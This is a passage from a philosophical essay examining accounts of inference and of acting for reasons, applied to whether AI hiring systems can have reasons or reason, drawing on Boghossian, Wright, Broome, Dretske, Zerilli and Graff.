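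In a simpler case, a toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog fetches a ball to play with whoever has come home. Both seem to know who is at the door, and it is hard to see how they could know except by inference. But they probably don't have a concept of one thing supporting another.

Boghossian can say that an adult's taking is tacit. Smithies grants that reflective adults usually have a standing belief that their premises support their conclusions, but denies that this belief has to guide the inference. Sometimes a person believes that her premises support her conclusion only because she finds herself disposed to infer the conclusion when she supposes the premises are true. Smithies also disputes Boghossian's example of a tennis player whose general intention supposedly controls his strokes without inference. The player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to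 his left, believes it is coming to his left, and so forms the intention to hit a backhand now, which looks like an inference made too quickly to notice.

Taking also fails to separate inference from association, as Smithies shows with a variation on the depressive. This man does take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, but through a quirk of association, this causes him to believe that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred that he is a king. If the same associative process had produced the belief about suffering, that would not have been an inference either, even though he would have met the taking condition as stated. This is a strong argument against using the condition to define inference, but a weaker one against the claim that inference requires taking among other things, because Boghossian has always accepted that the taking must cause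 the conclusion in the right way.

### Responsibility for results

Boghossian's other main reason is that people are responsible for their reasoning, which seems to require that reasoning be an action under their control. The philosopher Mark Richard objects, as Smithies reports, that we also hold people responsible for results they control only indirectly, such as ill health after a series of bad decisions. People can choose which questions to consider, what to pay attention to and what evidence to gather. They might be responsible for their inferences because of these choices, even if inferring is not itself an action.

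Smithies replies on Boghossian's behalf that we hold people responsible for the quality of the reasons on which they base their conclusions, and nobody's health is based on reasons. But the reply proves too much, because we also criticise people who ignore what they plainly see, and Boghossian does not think that believing what one sees requires taking anything to support that belief. If Richard is right, responsibility is a poor guide to which things infer. A system might lack responsibility because it cannot manage its own thinking, and this would not show that it draws no inferences.

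### Inference as a case of acting for a reason

Wright uses a dilemma to argue for dropping the condition. Suppose a thinker's inference is controlled by a state that represents her premises as supporting her conclusion. If the state's content is general, to the effect that any step of a certain kind is proper, she still has to work out that the present step is of that kind, which is another inference. If its content is specific to this step, she needs a new state for each of the endless inferences she can make, and it seems she could reach these states only by inferring them from something general. The regress stops only if some states can guide thought without the thinker having to process their content. But then thought includes some proper moves that no taking controls, and Wright sees no reason why ordinary inferences should not be among them.

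The remaining account is the Simple Proposal. It holds that a thinker infers q from certain premises when she accepts them, moves to accepting q, and does so *for the reason that* she accepts them. Her acceptance of the premises must completely explain the move, so someone who comes to believe in God because the belief would benefit her, as in Pascal's Wager, has not inferred that God exists.

These accounts model inference on ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain what she does, and she need not also appreciate that they give her a good reason to do it. Her behaviour conforms to the norm of doing what you believe will satisfy your desires unless there is an overriding reason not to, but she does not consult the norm or intend to follow it. If she routinely failed to act in line with her supposed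 beliefs and desires, nobody would have grounds for saying she had them.

Wright thinks basic rules of inference work in the same way. Conforming to them, at least broadly, is part of having beliefs at all, so he denies that this conformity is a mere disposition. A thing can always lack a disposition, as some glasses do not break when struck, but nothing could be a believer if its beliefs almost never conformed to basic logic.

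Wright admits that this leaves a gap, because people also reason in regular but fallacious patterns. Many would go from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" to "the streets aren't wet". Conforming to a fallacy can hardly be part of having beliefs, so something else must make this step an inference. Wright says that an account of what it is to act for specific reasons would tell us what that is, but he has no such account.

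Wright's Simple Proposal makes it harder for Baum and colleagues to separate reasons from reasoning. If the hiring system literally accepted that April is a weaker candidate for the reason that it accepts that she has less experience, then on this proposal it would have inferred that she is weaker. The less an account requires for inference, the harder it is to say that a machine has reasons in the ordinary sense but does not reason. Baum and colleagues can still reply that they use "reason" more loosely than Wright, or that the system does not accept anything.

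### Rules that seem right

In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) keeps the idea that reasoning is following a rule, and uses dispositions to explain it. On his account, someone follows a rule when she is disposed to act in a certain way and for that way of acting to seem right to her relative to the rule. If you ask her to pick a number at random and she says 125, her answer will not seem right to her in the way it would if you had asked for the sum of 68 and 57.

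Seeming right is an attitude that involves being open to correction, not a feeling. Someone who answers "54" when asked for nine times six recognises that she could check, for instance by subtracting 6 from 60, and is disposed to give up her answer if it no longer seems right. If she had picked a number at random, there would be nothing to check.

None of this requires the reasoner to think about reasons. A person playing the childish game of not stepping on the lines may think she has no reason to avoid them, and even chide herself for playing, yet stepping on one still seems wrong to her. Broome adds that when a reasoner believes a conclusion and the step from the premises seems right to her, we can count this as implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion. Taking is then a by-product of the account. McHugh and Way are unconvinced, because seeming right is so weak that it might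 support only the Negative Condition.

Broome's account is dispositional but not deflationary. It requires a reasoner to be ready to withdraw a conclusion as well as reach it, whereas a deflationary account requires only that the reasoner reach it. A program that recalculated its ranking by another method and corrected it when the results differed would have something like part of what Broome requires. It is harder to say whether the ranking would ever *seem right* to the program, though Broome allows that this attitude may consist in a complex disposition.

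In his 2013 book, Broome describes reasoning as a rule-guided operation on contents, in which the reasoner works with what she believes and does not think about her own beliefs. The rule for modus ponens is to derive q from p and "if p then q". In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris objects that deriving q means coming to believe it by reasoning, so the rule is about beliefs after all. Removing the beliefs leaves a general truth about propositions, which is not an instruction to do anything.

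### Content and logical form

Kornblith's account requires only that transitions depend on content. The thinker doesn't have to follow rules, and nothing has to seem right to the thinker. Boghossian objected that the habitual depressive makes such transitions too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object instead, in *Inferential Transitions*, that a system could have a built-in routine that takes it from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The routine need not be an association, because conditioning may be unable to undo it. But it works only for rain and streets, unlike a logical rule, which works for any subject.

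On one account, the core of inference is a *bare inferential transition*. The thoughts involved must have parts arranged in a definite structure, like the words in a sentence and unlike the parts of a picture. The thinker's mental architecture must contain a rule that applies to the thoughts because of that structure, and nothing else may intervene to produce the result. If the rule is that whatever is an "adjective noun" is a "noun", then someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will, other things being equal, go on to think that Bertha is a cow. The thinker does not have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress does not start.

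Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum insist that having a rule in a mind's architecture is more than being disposed to conform to it. A rule belongs to the architecture if it correctly describes what the system would do without performance errors, such as those caused by limited memory or brain damage. A mind that constantly made such errors might contain a rule but seldom conform to it, while another might conform to a rule by association without containing it. The account also explains why Boghossian's imaginary creature, which goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, is not making an inference. Its transition depends on those particular contents and not on any general logical form.

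Much of their evidence concerns thinking that people do not notice. For example, students who endure brutal hazing to join a fraternity like it more afterwards than students who join a similar one without hazing. Association would predict the opposite, since the hazing was unpleasant. The usual explanation is that the hazed students believe they aren't stupid, and that only a stupid person would suffer so much for a mediocre group, so they conclude that the group must be excellent. The effect disappears in people with lowered self-esteem, as one would expect if it depends on the premise that they are not stupid.

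Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice it. This primed them for q, as if they had drawn the conclusion. Flashing q instead did not prime them for p, though an association between the two would probably have worked in both directions. The result is good evidence of an automatic process that respects logical form, but weaker evidence that the *person* inferred anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the thinker or some subsystem follows the rule.

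They reserve the term *rich inferential transition* for a step that the thinker is also disposed to endorse, by forming the thought "p, therefore q". A logician who believes modus ponens is invalid could still make the transition automatically, but she would not endorse it. They suggest that bare transitions already amount to implicit taking, and that rich ones involve explicit taking. On this view, a system could implicitly take its premises to support its conclusion without doing so explicitly.

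The account assumes that thoughts have sentence-like structure, which is controversial even for human minds. Only experiments on a trained network's internal workings could show whether the network has anything similar.

### Ruling out possibilities

Valaris accepts the taking condition but rejects the view that reasoning is a matter of following rules. He argues that when you reason about whether Socrates is mortal, you think about Socrates. A rule of reasoning is about what you may believe given your other beliefs, so you would need a further inference to get from the rule to a conclusion about Socrates.

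He proposes that to believe something is to rule out possibilities in which it is false. To believe that a conclusion follows from certain premises is to rule out every possibility in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If you already believe the premises, this leaves no possibility in which the conclusion is false, so you believe the conclusion. Taking the premises to support the conclusion and drawing the conclusion are then a single act, so no regress can arise between them. A woman who believes that the roses are red sees that they cannot be red without being coloured, and thereby concludes that they are coloured. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that she infers this only if she also has the thought that whatever is red is coloured.

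The philosopher Matthew Boyle, commenting on Valaris's paper, makes two objections. The first is that someone might rule out a combination of three circumstances without thinking that any two of them imply the absence of the third. The second is that recognising that something is impossible often seems to require inference. For example, I might realise that a figure in the distance can't be Kendra because I saw her behind me a moment ago and nobody moves that fast. Boyle still accepts the taking condition, but thinks that taking is a matter of how a person thinks, rather than a further belief. In *Inference and the taking condition*, Kietzmann (2018) similarly argues that taking is an aspect of the attitude of believing. If either is right, a search for a separate representation of support, in a brain or a machine, would fail.

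### A rival test

Hlobil thinks the debate should have started from the paradox about the wet streets instead of from "taking", which is too unclear to test a theory against because every theorist can give it a new meaning. It is hard to dispute that someone who draws a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad is seriously irrational, if her state of mind is possible at all. A good account of inference should explain what is wrong with her. Hlobil suspects that the taking condition seems plausible only because, when we try to imagine someone who infers without taking, we imagine this person instead.

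None of the three accounts Hlobil examines passes. Boghossian treats rule-following as primitive, so he cannot explain why it is irrational to follow a rule one believes to be wrong. Broome appeals to what seems right, but two lines can seem unequal to a perfectly rational person who knows they are equal. Wright would have to explain why it is irrational to act for a reason one thinks is bad, but he does not.

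McHugh and Way doubt that the test requires so much. Someone who infers from her horoscope that she will pass an exam, while judging that horoscopes are no guide to exams, is going wrong by her own standards, and this may simply be a basic form of irrationality. They compare her to someone who believes something while also believing there is no reason to believe it. That person is irrational too, but the explanation can't be that every belief includes a further belief that there is a reason for it, since anyone with one belief would then need infinitely many.

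The test is useful even if no theory has to explain its result, because it suggests something to look for in a machine. Suppose a hiring system judged that work experience is irrelevant to a job but kept ranking applicants by it. This alone would not rule out that the system infers, since people do such things and we call them irrational. We would have to ask whether it makes sense to call the system irrational too, or whether its judgement and its ranking are just two outputs that happen to disagree.

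### Inference below the level of the person

Psychologists have long said that the visual system infers the size and distance of objects from the light that reaches the eye. Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, deny that this is literally true, even on a very permissive version of the taking condition. A reasoner can satisfy their version by having an explicit attitude, by following a rule, or just by being disposed to regard the step as correct or to act as if it were. The last option is close to what McHugh and Way call treating. But all three need a subject, and a part of the visual system isn't one. It has a function, as the heart does, but no goals or preferences. It also lacks the concepts the supposed inferences involve, such as angle and distance, because having a concept means being able to use it in more than one narrow task.

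They add that the literal claim would explain little. If small reasoners inside a person explain how the person thinks, we still need to explain how the small reasoners think. If we can do that without more reasoners, we could have explained the person the same way.

The talk of inference can still be useful. Ludwig and Munroe call a process *ratiomorphic* if its causal structure maps onto a system of representations and rules in a way that shows how it produces suitable outputs from its inputs. For example, according to Emmert's Law, an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up on the retina. We can picture someone calculating the size from the other two figures, and so predict, correctly, that misleading signs of distance will produce mistakes about size. When two equal bars lie across a picture of a receding railway track, the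 upper one looks longer. The description summarises how the process is organised and helps researchers work out what kind of mechanism to look for, though nothing in the visual system is drawing a conclusion.

This is a precedent for the deflationary reading of AI. One could say that a hiring system concludes from April's short work history that she is a weaker candidate, and mean only that its workings are organised as if it did. That would still claim more than Baum and colleagues do in their footnote, because a ratiomorphic process needs an internal organisation that matches the reasoning as well as the right disposition.

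Ludwig and Munroe also deny that the states inside the visual system are genuine representations, which some users of reason explanations may not want to accept. One row of parked cars may correspond exactly to the next, but neither represents the other, and a map represents a city only because someone uses it to find the way. Likewise, engineers can let voltages stand for 1 and 0, but this does not give the machine a task of its own. A hiring system, unlike the visual system, is not part of a larger thinker, so we cannot assume it has no subject just because a module has none. But Ludwig and Munroe's point about concepts would apply to a program that can use information about work experience only to rank applicants.

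The accounts cannot be ranked from least to most demanding. A simple logic program that never checks its results might come close to meeting Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions but not Broome's, while a creature that thinks in pictures and corrects its mistakes might meet only Broome's.

| Account | What it requires | What one would have to find in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues' deflationary sense | A disposition to reach certain conclusions given certain premises | Outputs that depend regularly on inputs |
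| Ludwig and Munroe on ratiomorphic processes, which are not real inferences | A causal structure that maps onto a piece of reasoning and yields suitable outputs | Internal steps that correspond to premises, rules and a conclusion |
| Kornblith | Transitions between representations that depend on their content | Internal states that are about something, and whose effects depend on what they are about |
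| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, bare transitions | A logical rule in the architecture that operates on the structure of thoughts | States with sentence-like parts, and a rule that applies to them whatever their subject |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, rich transitions | A bare transition that the thinker is disposed to endorse | In addition, a disposition to think "p, therefore q" |
| McHugh and Way, a partial account | Treating the premises as supporting the conclusion, and a commitment to their doing so | Steps that are open to criticism as the system's own if the premises give no support |
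| Smithies | The right kind of causal dependence between person-level representations of premises and conclusion | States that belong to the system as a whole, and a difference between basing one on another and merely triggering it |
| Wright | Accepting the conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises | States of acceptance that broadly conform to basic logic, and grounds for calling some of them the system's reasons for others |
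| Broome | A disposition to draw the conclusion and for this to seem right, subject to correction | Something that plays the part of seeming right, and a readiness to withdraw a conclusion that fails a check |
| Valaris | A belief-like state of taking the conclusion to follow, which consists in ruling out possibilities | An ability to consider alternatives and exclude those in which the premises are true and the conclusion false |
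| Boghossian | Taking the premises to support the conclusion, and drawing it because of this | A person-level state of taking that controls the step, though he offers no analysis that would help to identify one |

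## Whether acting for a reason requires reasoning, in people and in machines

Wright explains inference as moving to a conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises, but he admits that he cannot say what it is to do something for a specific reason. Philosophers of action have several accounts of this. If the right account requires prior reasoning, then anyone who grants that a hiring system has reasons has also granted that it reasons, and Baum and colleagues' disclaimer fails.

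### Deliberating for a reason

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that people must be able to act for reasons without deliberating first, because deliberating is itself a voluntary activity that people do for reasons. Suppose Herbert spends ten minutes comparing April with another applicant because the two look equally good. That is his reason for deliberating. If he could act for it only after deliberating about whether to deliberate, he would need a reason for that earlier deliberation too, and another deliberation before it, so he could never begin. Arpaly and Schroeder find similar trouble in views that appeal to past deliberation, or to deliberation a person could have done but didn't.

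They conclude that we can think and act for reasons through some processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary. Once we admit that such processes exist, we can recognise them everywhere. On this view, deliberation is a valuable tool that people use now and then, when it is hard to see what to do.

Smithies thinks a tennis player's choice of stroke rests on an inference too quick to notice. The player does not decide to make that inference, so it starts no regress. Someone could therefore accept everything Arpaly and Schroeder say and still hold that every action done for a reason comes from an automatic inference of this sort. The regress returns if inferring is something we do for reasons, as it may be for Boghossian, who treats it as an activity with an aim. So acting for a reason is least likely to require reasoning in the demanding senses, and reasoning in those senses would also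 be the most surprising to find in a machine.

### Competence without a judgement about reasons

If deliberation does not make an action one done for a reason, something else must. In *Determined by Reasons*, Mantel (2018) proposes that a competence does. Mantel also co-wrote the 2022 paper on hiring systems, but the book is about people acting for normative reasons, meaning good ones.

In a review of *Determined by Reasons*, Littlejohn illustrates the account with Agnes, who has promised to make breakfast and butters the toast. She butters it for the reason that she promised, provided that the promise is a reason to butter the toast, she believes that she made it, and her action manifests a competence to do what reasons of that kind favour. To have this competence, Agnes has to be good at forming accurate beliefs about the relevant facts, at being moved to do what those facts favour, and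 at carrying it out.

Mantel rejects the simpler theory that Agnes acts for a reason if her beliefs and desires cause her action, because of cases like one from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber realises that he could kill someone by letting go of the rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. The thought caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. On Mantel's account, his slip does not manifest the right dispositions.

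The competence need not involve any belief about reasons. A person may reflect and conclude that she ought to do something, but her desires can also lead her to act for a good reason when she has no view about whether it is good. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but Jim's plight moves him to help. Littlejohn counts it in Mantel's favour that, on her account, Huck can act for a good reason despite this belief.

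So far this supports the functional account of machines, since it separates acting for a reason from judging that something is a reason. But the book also treats motivating reasons as the contents of mental states, and so as "part of our mental life". Agnes might pour a liquid into a pot because it is water but hesitate if told it was H2O, although the fact is the same. Mantel infers that one fact can correspond to different motivating reasons. An entry in April's file is not obviously the content of anyone's mental state. The 2022 paper explicitly uses "motivating reason" more loosely, so it does not contradict the book, but the book's stricter theory does not support that looser usage either.

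The middle part of the competence would be the hardest to find in a hiring system. The system may read files accurately and can easily print a ranking, but it is much less clear that anything moves it to do what the facts favour. If it learned to copy the choices of past managers, it will do what good reasons favour only where the managers did. Littlejohn raises a related doubt about people. Kant's shopkeeper reliably gives correct change, but he does so to protect his reputation, so his disposition to do what is right comes from the wrong source.

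### Representing something as a reason

Unlike Mantel, Singh holds in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* that a consideration is someone's motivating reason only if she represents it as a normative reason for what she does and this representation explains her action in the right way. Suppose Jordy knows that volunteering for a charity would help others and that this counts in favour of doing it, but he volunteers only because it will impress someone he likes. He represents both considerations as reasons, but only the second explains why he volunteers, so only the second is his motivating reason.

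Singh argues that when we learn someone's reason for acting, we see what counted in favor of the action from her point of view. The action may still have been foolish or wrong, but it makes a minimal kind of sense, so we can ask whether it was rational. If nothing had seemed to her to count in its favor, it would not make even this minimal sense.

The obvious counterexamples are people who act on considerations they don't regard as reasons. For example, a man goes downstairs yet again to check that he has locked the door, though he knows that the tiny chance of having forgotten is no reason to go. Singh replies that either the man does represent that chance as a reason on some level, or a compulsion is pushing him and he is not acting for a reason. The weakness of this reply is that it works for every such case. No example could count against the theory unless we can find out what the man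 represents on some level without first deciding whether he acts for a reason.

The representation requires only that the agent apply the concept of counting in favour. She need not have a word for it, believe that the consideration counts in favour, or think that she ought to do the thing all things considered. Singh says that if small children and some animals act for reasons, then of course they have this concept. Someone who thinks hiring programs act for reasons could say the same about them. Singh's reply links acting for reasons to having the concept, but it doesn't establish which creatures or machines do both.

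*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* examines a position between Mantel's and Singh's, that we can respond to a consideration *as a reason* without representing it as one. The paper calls this position promising but says it requires a reductive account of reasons for action, one that explains what a reason is in other terms. The functional account seems to need something similar. If nothing in the hiring system represents April's inexperience as a reason, then something about how the system uses the information must make it one, and Baum and colleagues have to say what that is without using the word "reason" again.

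### The case of animals

Animals are a useful test because many seem to act for reasons, although few people think they deliberate. In *Practical Animal Reasoning*, Niederl (2021) describes the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock's view that some animals act for reasons and in the light of them.

Glock holds that an animal's behaviour counts as action only if its response is not tied to the stimulus. A dog, for example, can learn not to attack strangers, so the same sight can lead it to do different things. The animal's picture of the world must also be separate from its desires. A leopard frog is said to snap its tongue at any black spot it sees, even if the spot is not a fly or the frog is not hungry. For the frog, seeing the spot and going for it are one state. A pig, by contrast, can know where the mud is and seek it out only when it wants to wallow. Glock takes reasons to be facts in the world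 as they appear to the animal, so an animal that uses such facts to pursue its own goals is acting for reasons, even if it never thinks of them as reasons.

Some philosophers object that acting in the light of a reason requires being able to reflect on it. They argue that reflecting on a reason requires thinking of it as a reason, which requires the concept of a reason, and that having this concept requires language. Glock denies that acting in the light of a reason requires the ability to reflect on it. His argument, which resembles Arpaly and Schroeder's, is that nobody could develop this ability if she did not already have reasons to reflect on.

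The philosopher Maria Alvarez doubts that most animals can act for reasons. In her view, acting for a reason means appreciating that a fact favours the action, and facts have the structure of propositions, which most animals cannot grasp. Niederl, by contrast, argues that some animals meet Glock's own criteria for having a concept and can therefore think of reasons as reasons without language. He also cites experimental evidence that animals attribute intentions to others.

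Niederl's conclusion counts partly against the view that acting for a reason requires little of an agent. If chimpanzees can think of reasons as reasons, they are not a counterexample to Singh. Niederl also hopes to show that animals can reason. If they can, they are not examples of acting for a reason without reasoning either. Only Glock's version, on which animals have reasons but do not think of them as reasons, clearly separates acting for a reason from reasoning.

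Glock's version gives little support to the idea that the hiring system acts for reasons. Once trained, a typical ranking program gives the same result for the same files, so its response is tied to the stimulus. It also has no desire that could vary independently of its information, so it can't register that April has little experience and then disregard this because it wants something different today. In that respect, it is closer to the frog than to the pig. A language model following instructions looks more like the pig, since it will use the same file differently depending on whether the user wants the most experienced applicant or the cheapest. However, Glock speaks of goals that the animal has adopted for itself, and the model's goal may only be the user's.

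*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a bolder claim for language models. It requires only weak responsiveness to reasons, an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive if it has an inner mechanism that could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least some other situation, and would act on it there. The paper says current language models arguably show some responsiveness, because they could not handle demanding conversations without keeping track of what their users want. It then raises the question of why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons should be unable to respond to its own. One answer is that the system may have no reasons of its own. A good waiter responds to what the diners want whether or not he is hungry, but we already know that he has wants of his own, while it is disputed whether a language model has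 any.

### How learning could make a state a reason

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a condition that mentions neither concepts nor reflection. He asked when the content of an inner state, meaning what the state is about, helps to explain behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't help to break it. Similarly, a brain state about butterflies could make a bird turn away without its content playing any part.

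Dretske's answer appeals to learning. Suppose a state in a bird's brain indicates that an orange butterfly is nearby, in that it reliably occurs when there is one and not otherwise. At first the state has no particular effect on whether the bird eats. Then the bird eats an orange butterfly and gets sick, and from then on the state makes it turn away. If the state had indicated something else, such as a green leaf, the bird would not have learned to turn away in response to it. So what the state indicates explains why it now makes the bird turn away, and Dretske thinks this is what it takes for the bird to act for a reason.

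The condition excludes thermostats and pure instinct. The metal strip in an old thermostat switches on the heating because it indicates the temperature, but an engineer connected the strip to the heating, so the explanation depends on what the engineer knew and wanted. Natural selection may explain why a moth's ancestors came to have certain wiring, but the moth inherits that wiring regardless of what its own states have indicated during its life.

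Training a neural network looks very much like meeting this condition. The network starts with random connection strengths. It receives thousands of old applications and produces a score for each. An algorithm compares the scores with the company's decisions, then changes every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose that some unit in the network is active when a file lists little work experience, and that the company usually rejected such applicants. The algorithm will tend to strengthen the path from that unit to a low score, because the unit's activity went together with little experience, which went together with rejection.

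Dretske's standard helps with a problem that the functional account left open. The stray character affects April's rank because a fault in how the program reads files makes it misread her experience. Training did not produce this effect on the basis of anything the character indicates, so by that standard the character is not a reason. If the files of weak applicants had often contained the character and the network had learned to use it, the character would be a reason, although a very poor one, and this seems the right verdict.

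One ground for doubt is that the bird learns from what happens to it, whereas nothing happens to a network when it ranks someone badly. Its engineers choose what counts as an error. This makes the network more like the thermostat, but the engineer who builds a thermostat decides what the strip will do, while a network's engineers usually don't know in advance what each unit will come to do. Training may also leave some accidental connections that never made the scores worse. States that affect the output through these connections would not be reasons, even if many of the network's other states were.

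Copied programs are harder to classify. The program on Herbert's computer may never have learned anything, because its makers trained one network and installed copies of it at a hundred companies. If each installation is a separate system, the program inherited its wiring much as the moth did, and Dretske's condition excludes it. If all the installations are one system, each has the original's history. The second view is more attractive, because it would be odd if April's inexperience could be the reason for her ranking on one machine but not for an identical ranking on another. But nothing in Dretske's condition itself supports it.

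This condition doesn't require a system to take one thing to support another, to follow a rule or to check its conclusions. If Dretske is right, a thing can act for a reason without reasoning in any of those senses. But on his account, having the right pattern of inputs and outputs isn't enough to act for reasons. In principle, a programmer could write a table that gives every possible application the same score as the trained network does. The table would have the same dispositions as the network, so it would reason just as well in the deflationary sense, but by Dretske's standard it would have no reasons.

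### Reasons from the outside

Zerilli's defence of reason explanations of machines, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), makes such differences in history unimportant. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and rely on what the parts are for, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

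Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move by calculating the flow of electrons, and reading its millions of lines of code would hardly be better. But if we suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, we can rank the twenty or thirty legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four or so. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system, and there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs.

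Zerilli first argues from parity that a machine doing a person's job should, other things being equal, have to meet the same standard for explaining its decisions. People who sit on parole boards or approve loans explain their decisions by citing a few beliefs and aims, and we normally accept this. When a town council bans tall buildings, we want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with most of the councillors, and we don't ask for scans of their brains. Parity is especially appropriate for deep neural networks, which, like human brains, are hard to understand because so many processes interact in them.

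The other argument concerns what makes an explanation of a decision good, and it does not depend on the comparison with people. A good explanation has to be short enough to understand and has to let us predict what the decider would do in other cases, since that is how we check that the factors it cites influenced the decision. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires can do both, even if it is highly idealised and does not match what goes on inside the decider.

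Zerilli applies this to a network that classifies prisoners by their risk of reoffending, using 80 pieces of information about each. The information about a given prisoner corresponds to beliefs that someone has fed in. The network also has built-in beliefs, which are the generalisations it picked up in training. One of these might be that a prisoner is high-risk if his offence rates above 8 on a scale of 10 and he is over 21. If the network believed only this and a few similar rules about past offences and good behaviour, anyone could predict that it would class a well-behaved 18-year-old as low-risk after a first offence rated 7. Researchers found something similar with a real tool used in the United States, whose results they could predict from a person's age and number of previous convictions, even though the tool used 137 variables.

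Zerilli thinks these states are beliefs by analogy, rather than literally or just metaphorically, because they play the part in our interpretation of the machine that beliefs play in our interpretation of a person. Desires are harder to attribute. A thermostat at least works to restore a temperature when something disturbs it, but a risk tool only reproduces the responses it learned, so saying what it wants comes close to saying that it wants to do what it does. Zerilli concedes that such desires are somewhat trivial but thinks they still help us predict what the system will do, much as it helps to know that someone with certain beliefs about crime also sits on a parole board. The hiring program shares this feature with Glock's frog. Glock would say that it prevents the program from acting at all, while Zerilli thinks it makes the desire half of the explanation rather thin.

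*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also treats some AI systems as intentional agents, and points out that good answers to "why" questions are usually contrastive. Herbert wants to know why the system chose three other people *rather than* April, and an explanation that describes the system as choosing among options has the right form to answer him. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the parity between people and machines. People who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterward. If Herbert tells his colleagues that he shortlists for experience, he will find it awkward to pass over the next experienced applicant. His statement makes his later conduct more predictable, but when one program generates explanations of another, the explanations don't have this effect on the other program's behavior.

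The stress on prediction also allows explanations that Baum and colleagues should reject. Zerilli considers a risk model that receives criminal history and age but not race, though both are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race as the reason for a high score would be misleading to some extent, but Zerilli says it would be "a valuable explanation nonetheless" if it predicted the scores accurately. Baum and colleagues require a reason explanation to cite information on which the system actually relied, and this model never had information about race. *Justifiability and AI* is closer to them on this point. It says that effective explanations should supply motivating reasons, but its authors have called methods that build a simpler imitation of a model after the fact "fool's gold", because they don't show users what is going on inside the model.

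Taking the intentional stance toward a system also means attributing reasoning to it, not just reasons. Zerilli describes an experiment in which an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, because most of its pictures of wolves had snow in them. Zerilli explains this with a first-person argument in which the network believes that snow indicates a wolf, sees snow, and concludes that the animal is a wolf. This argument is a piece of reasoning, so if the success of the description is enough to make snow the network's reason, it seems to be enough to make the argument the network's reasoning too. Someone who adopts the stance can hardly accept the reason and disclaim the reasoning, except in the sense that both are analogies and so don't commit anyone to a process inside the network.

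### Graff's dilemma

Graff argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. There are two main families of views about reason explanations, and Graff tries to show that current methods of explaining black-box models cannot supply such explanations under either.

The first family of views holds that someone's reasons depend on the causes of her action or on her dispositions. The difficulty here is that a black-box model's states do not obviously ground normative attitudes. When Herbert counts experience in April's favour, he is disposed to do many things besides ranking her higher. He will defend his choice if a colleague objects, and feel that he has made a mistake if he finds he misread her CV. His attitude plausibly consists in a pattern of such dispositions, of which the hiring system has only the disposition to rank her higher. Graff's point leaves open whether a richer set of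 dispositions could be enough for a normative attitude, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think this single one is.

According to the second family, giving someone's reasons means interpreting her. The explanation must show her decision in a positive light from her own perspective. Graff infers from this that the explainer must be able to answer normative "why" questions about the decider accurately, and that the decider must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise.

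Suppose Herbert says that he rejected April because applicants like her soon leave for better jobs. If we ask why that counts against her, he may say that recruiting is expensive or that the team needs stability. Each answer mentions something he cares about. Suppose instead that the system rejected her for the same reason, and we ask why leaving early counts against an applicant *for the system*. An engineer can tell us that the training data penalised short stays. That explains what caused the rejection, but not what counted in favour of it from the system's perspective. An answer about the cost of recruiting would describe the company's perspective instead.

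Zerilli's view belongs in this second family, so Zerilli and Graff disagree over how much an interpretation has to do. Zerilli requires it to be brief and to predict well, while Graff requires it to make the decision look sensible from a point of view that the decider really has. Zerilli could answer that the system's function gives it a concern. If the company trained it to find people who will stay, then its aim is to find them, and the question about April has an answer. This is fairly convincing where a system's makers gave it a target that people would recognise as worth pursuing. It is less convincing for a system that only learned to reproduce old decisions, whose aim Zerilli admits is close to trivial.

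Graff's requirements are demanding, but they don't limit acting for reasons to articulate adults. The person giving the explanation has to answer the "why" questions, not the one whose reasons they are. When a dog fetches a ball because someone has come home, we can say that this counts in favour of fetching the ball because the dog likes to play. Dogs have concerns that we recognise. On this view, the hiring system fails to meet the requirements because it doesn't seem to have such concerns, and the complexity of its workings has little to do with it.

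### Forms of life

*Decision-makers without Reasons*, a dissertation Graff completed in March 2026, repeats the argument about motivating reasons and adds one about moral reasons. Graff thinks none of the main accounts of reasons convincingly answers whether an AI system can have moral reasons. Graff instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions that form the background to what people say and do. Graff concludes that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our form of life and will not in the foreseeable future.

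The argument does not extend easily to April's work experience. A dog shares only a small part of our form of life and presumably has no moral reasons, but it may still fetch a ball for a reason. The argument matters more to the possibility that the system marked April down because she is a Black woman. If Graff is right, a program could be built to ignore her race and sex, but no program could ignore them for the reason that considering them would be wrong.

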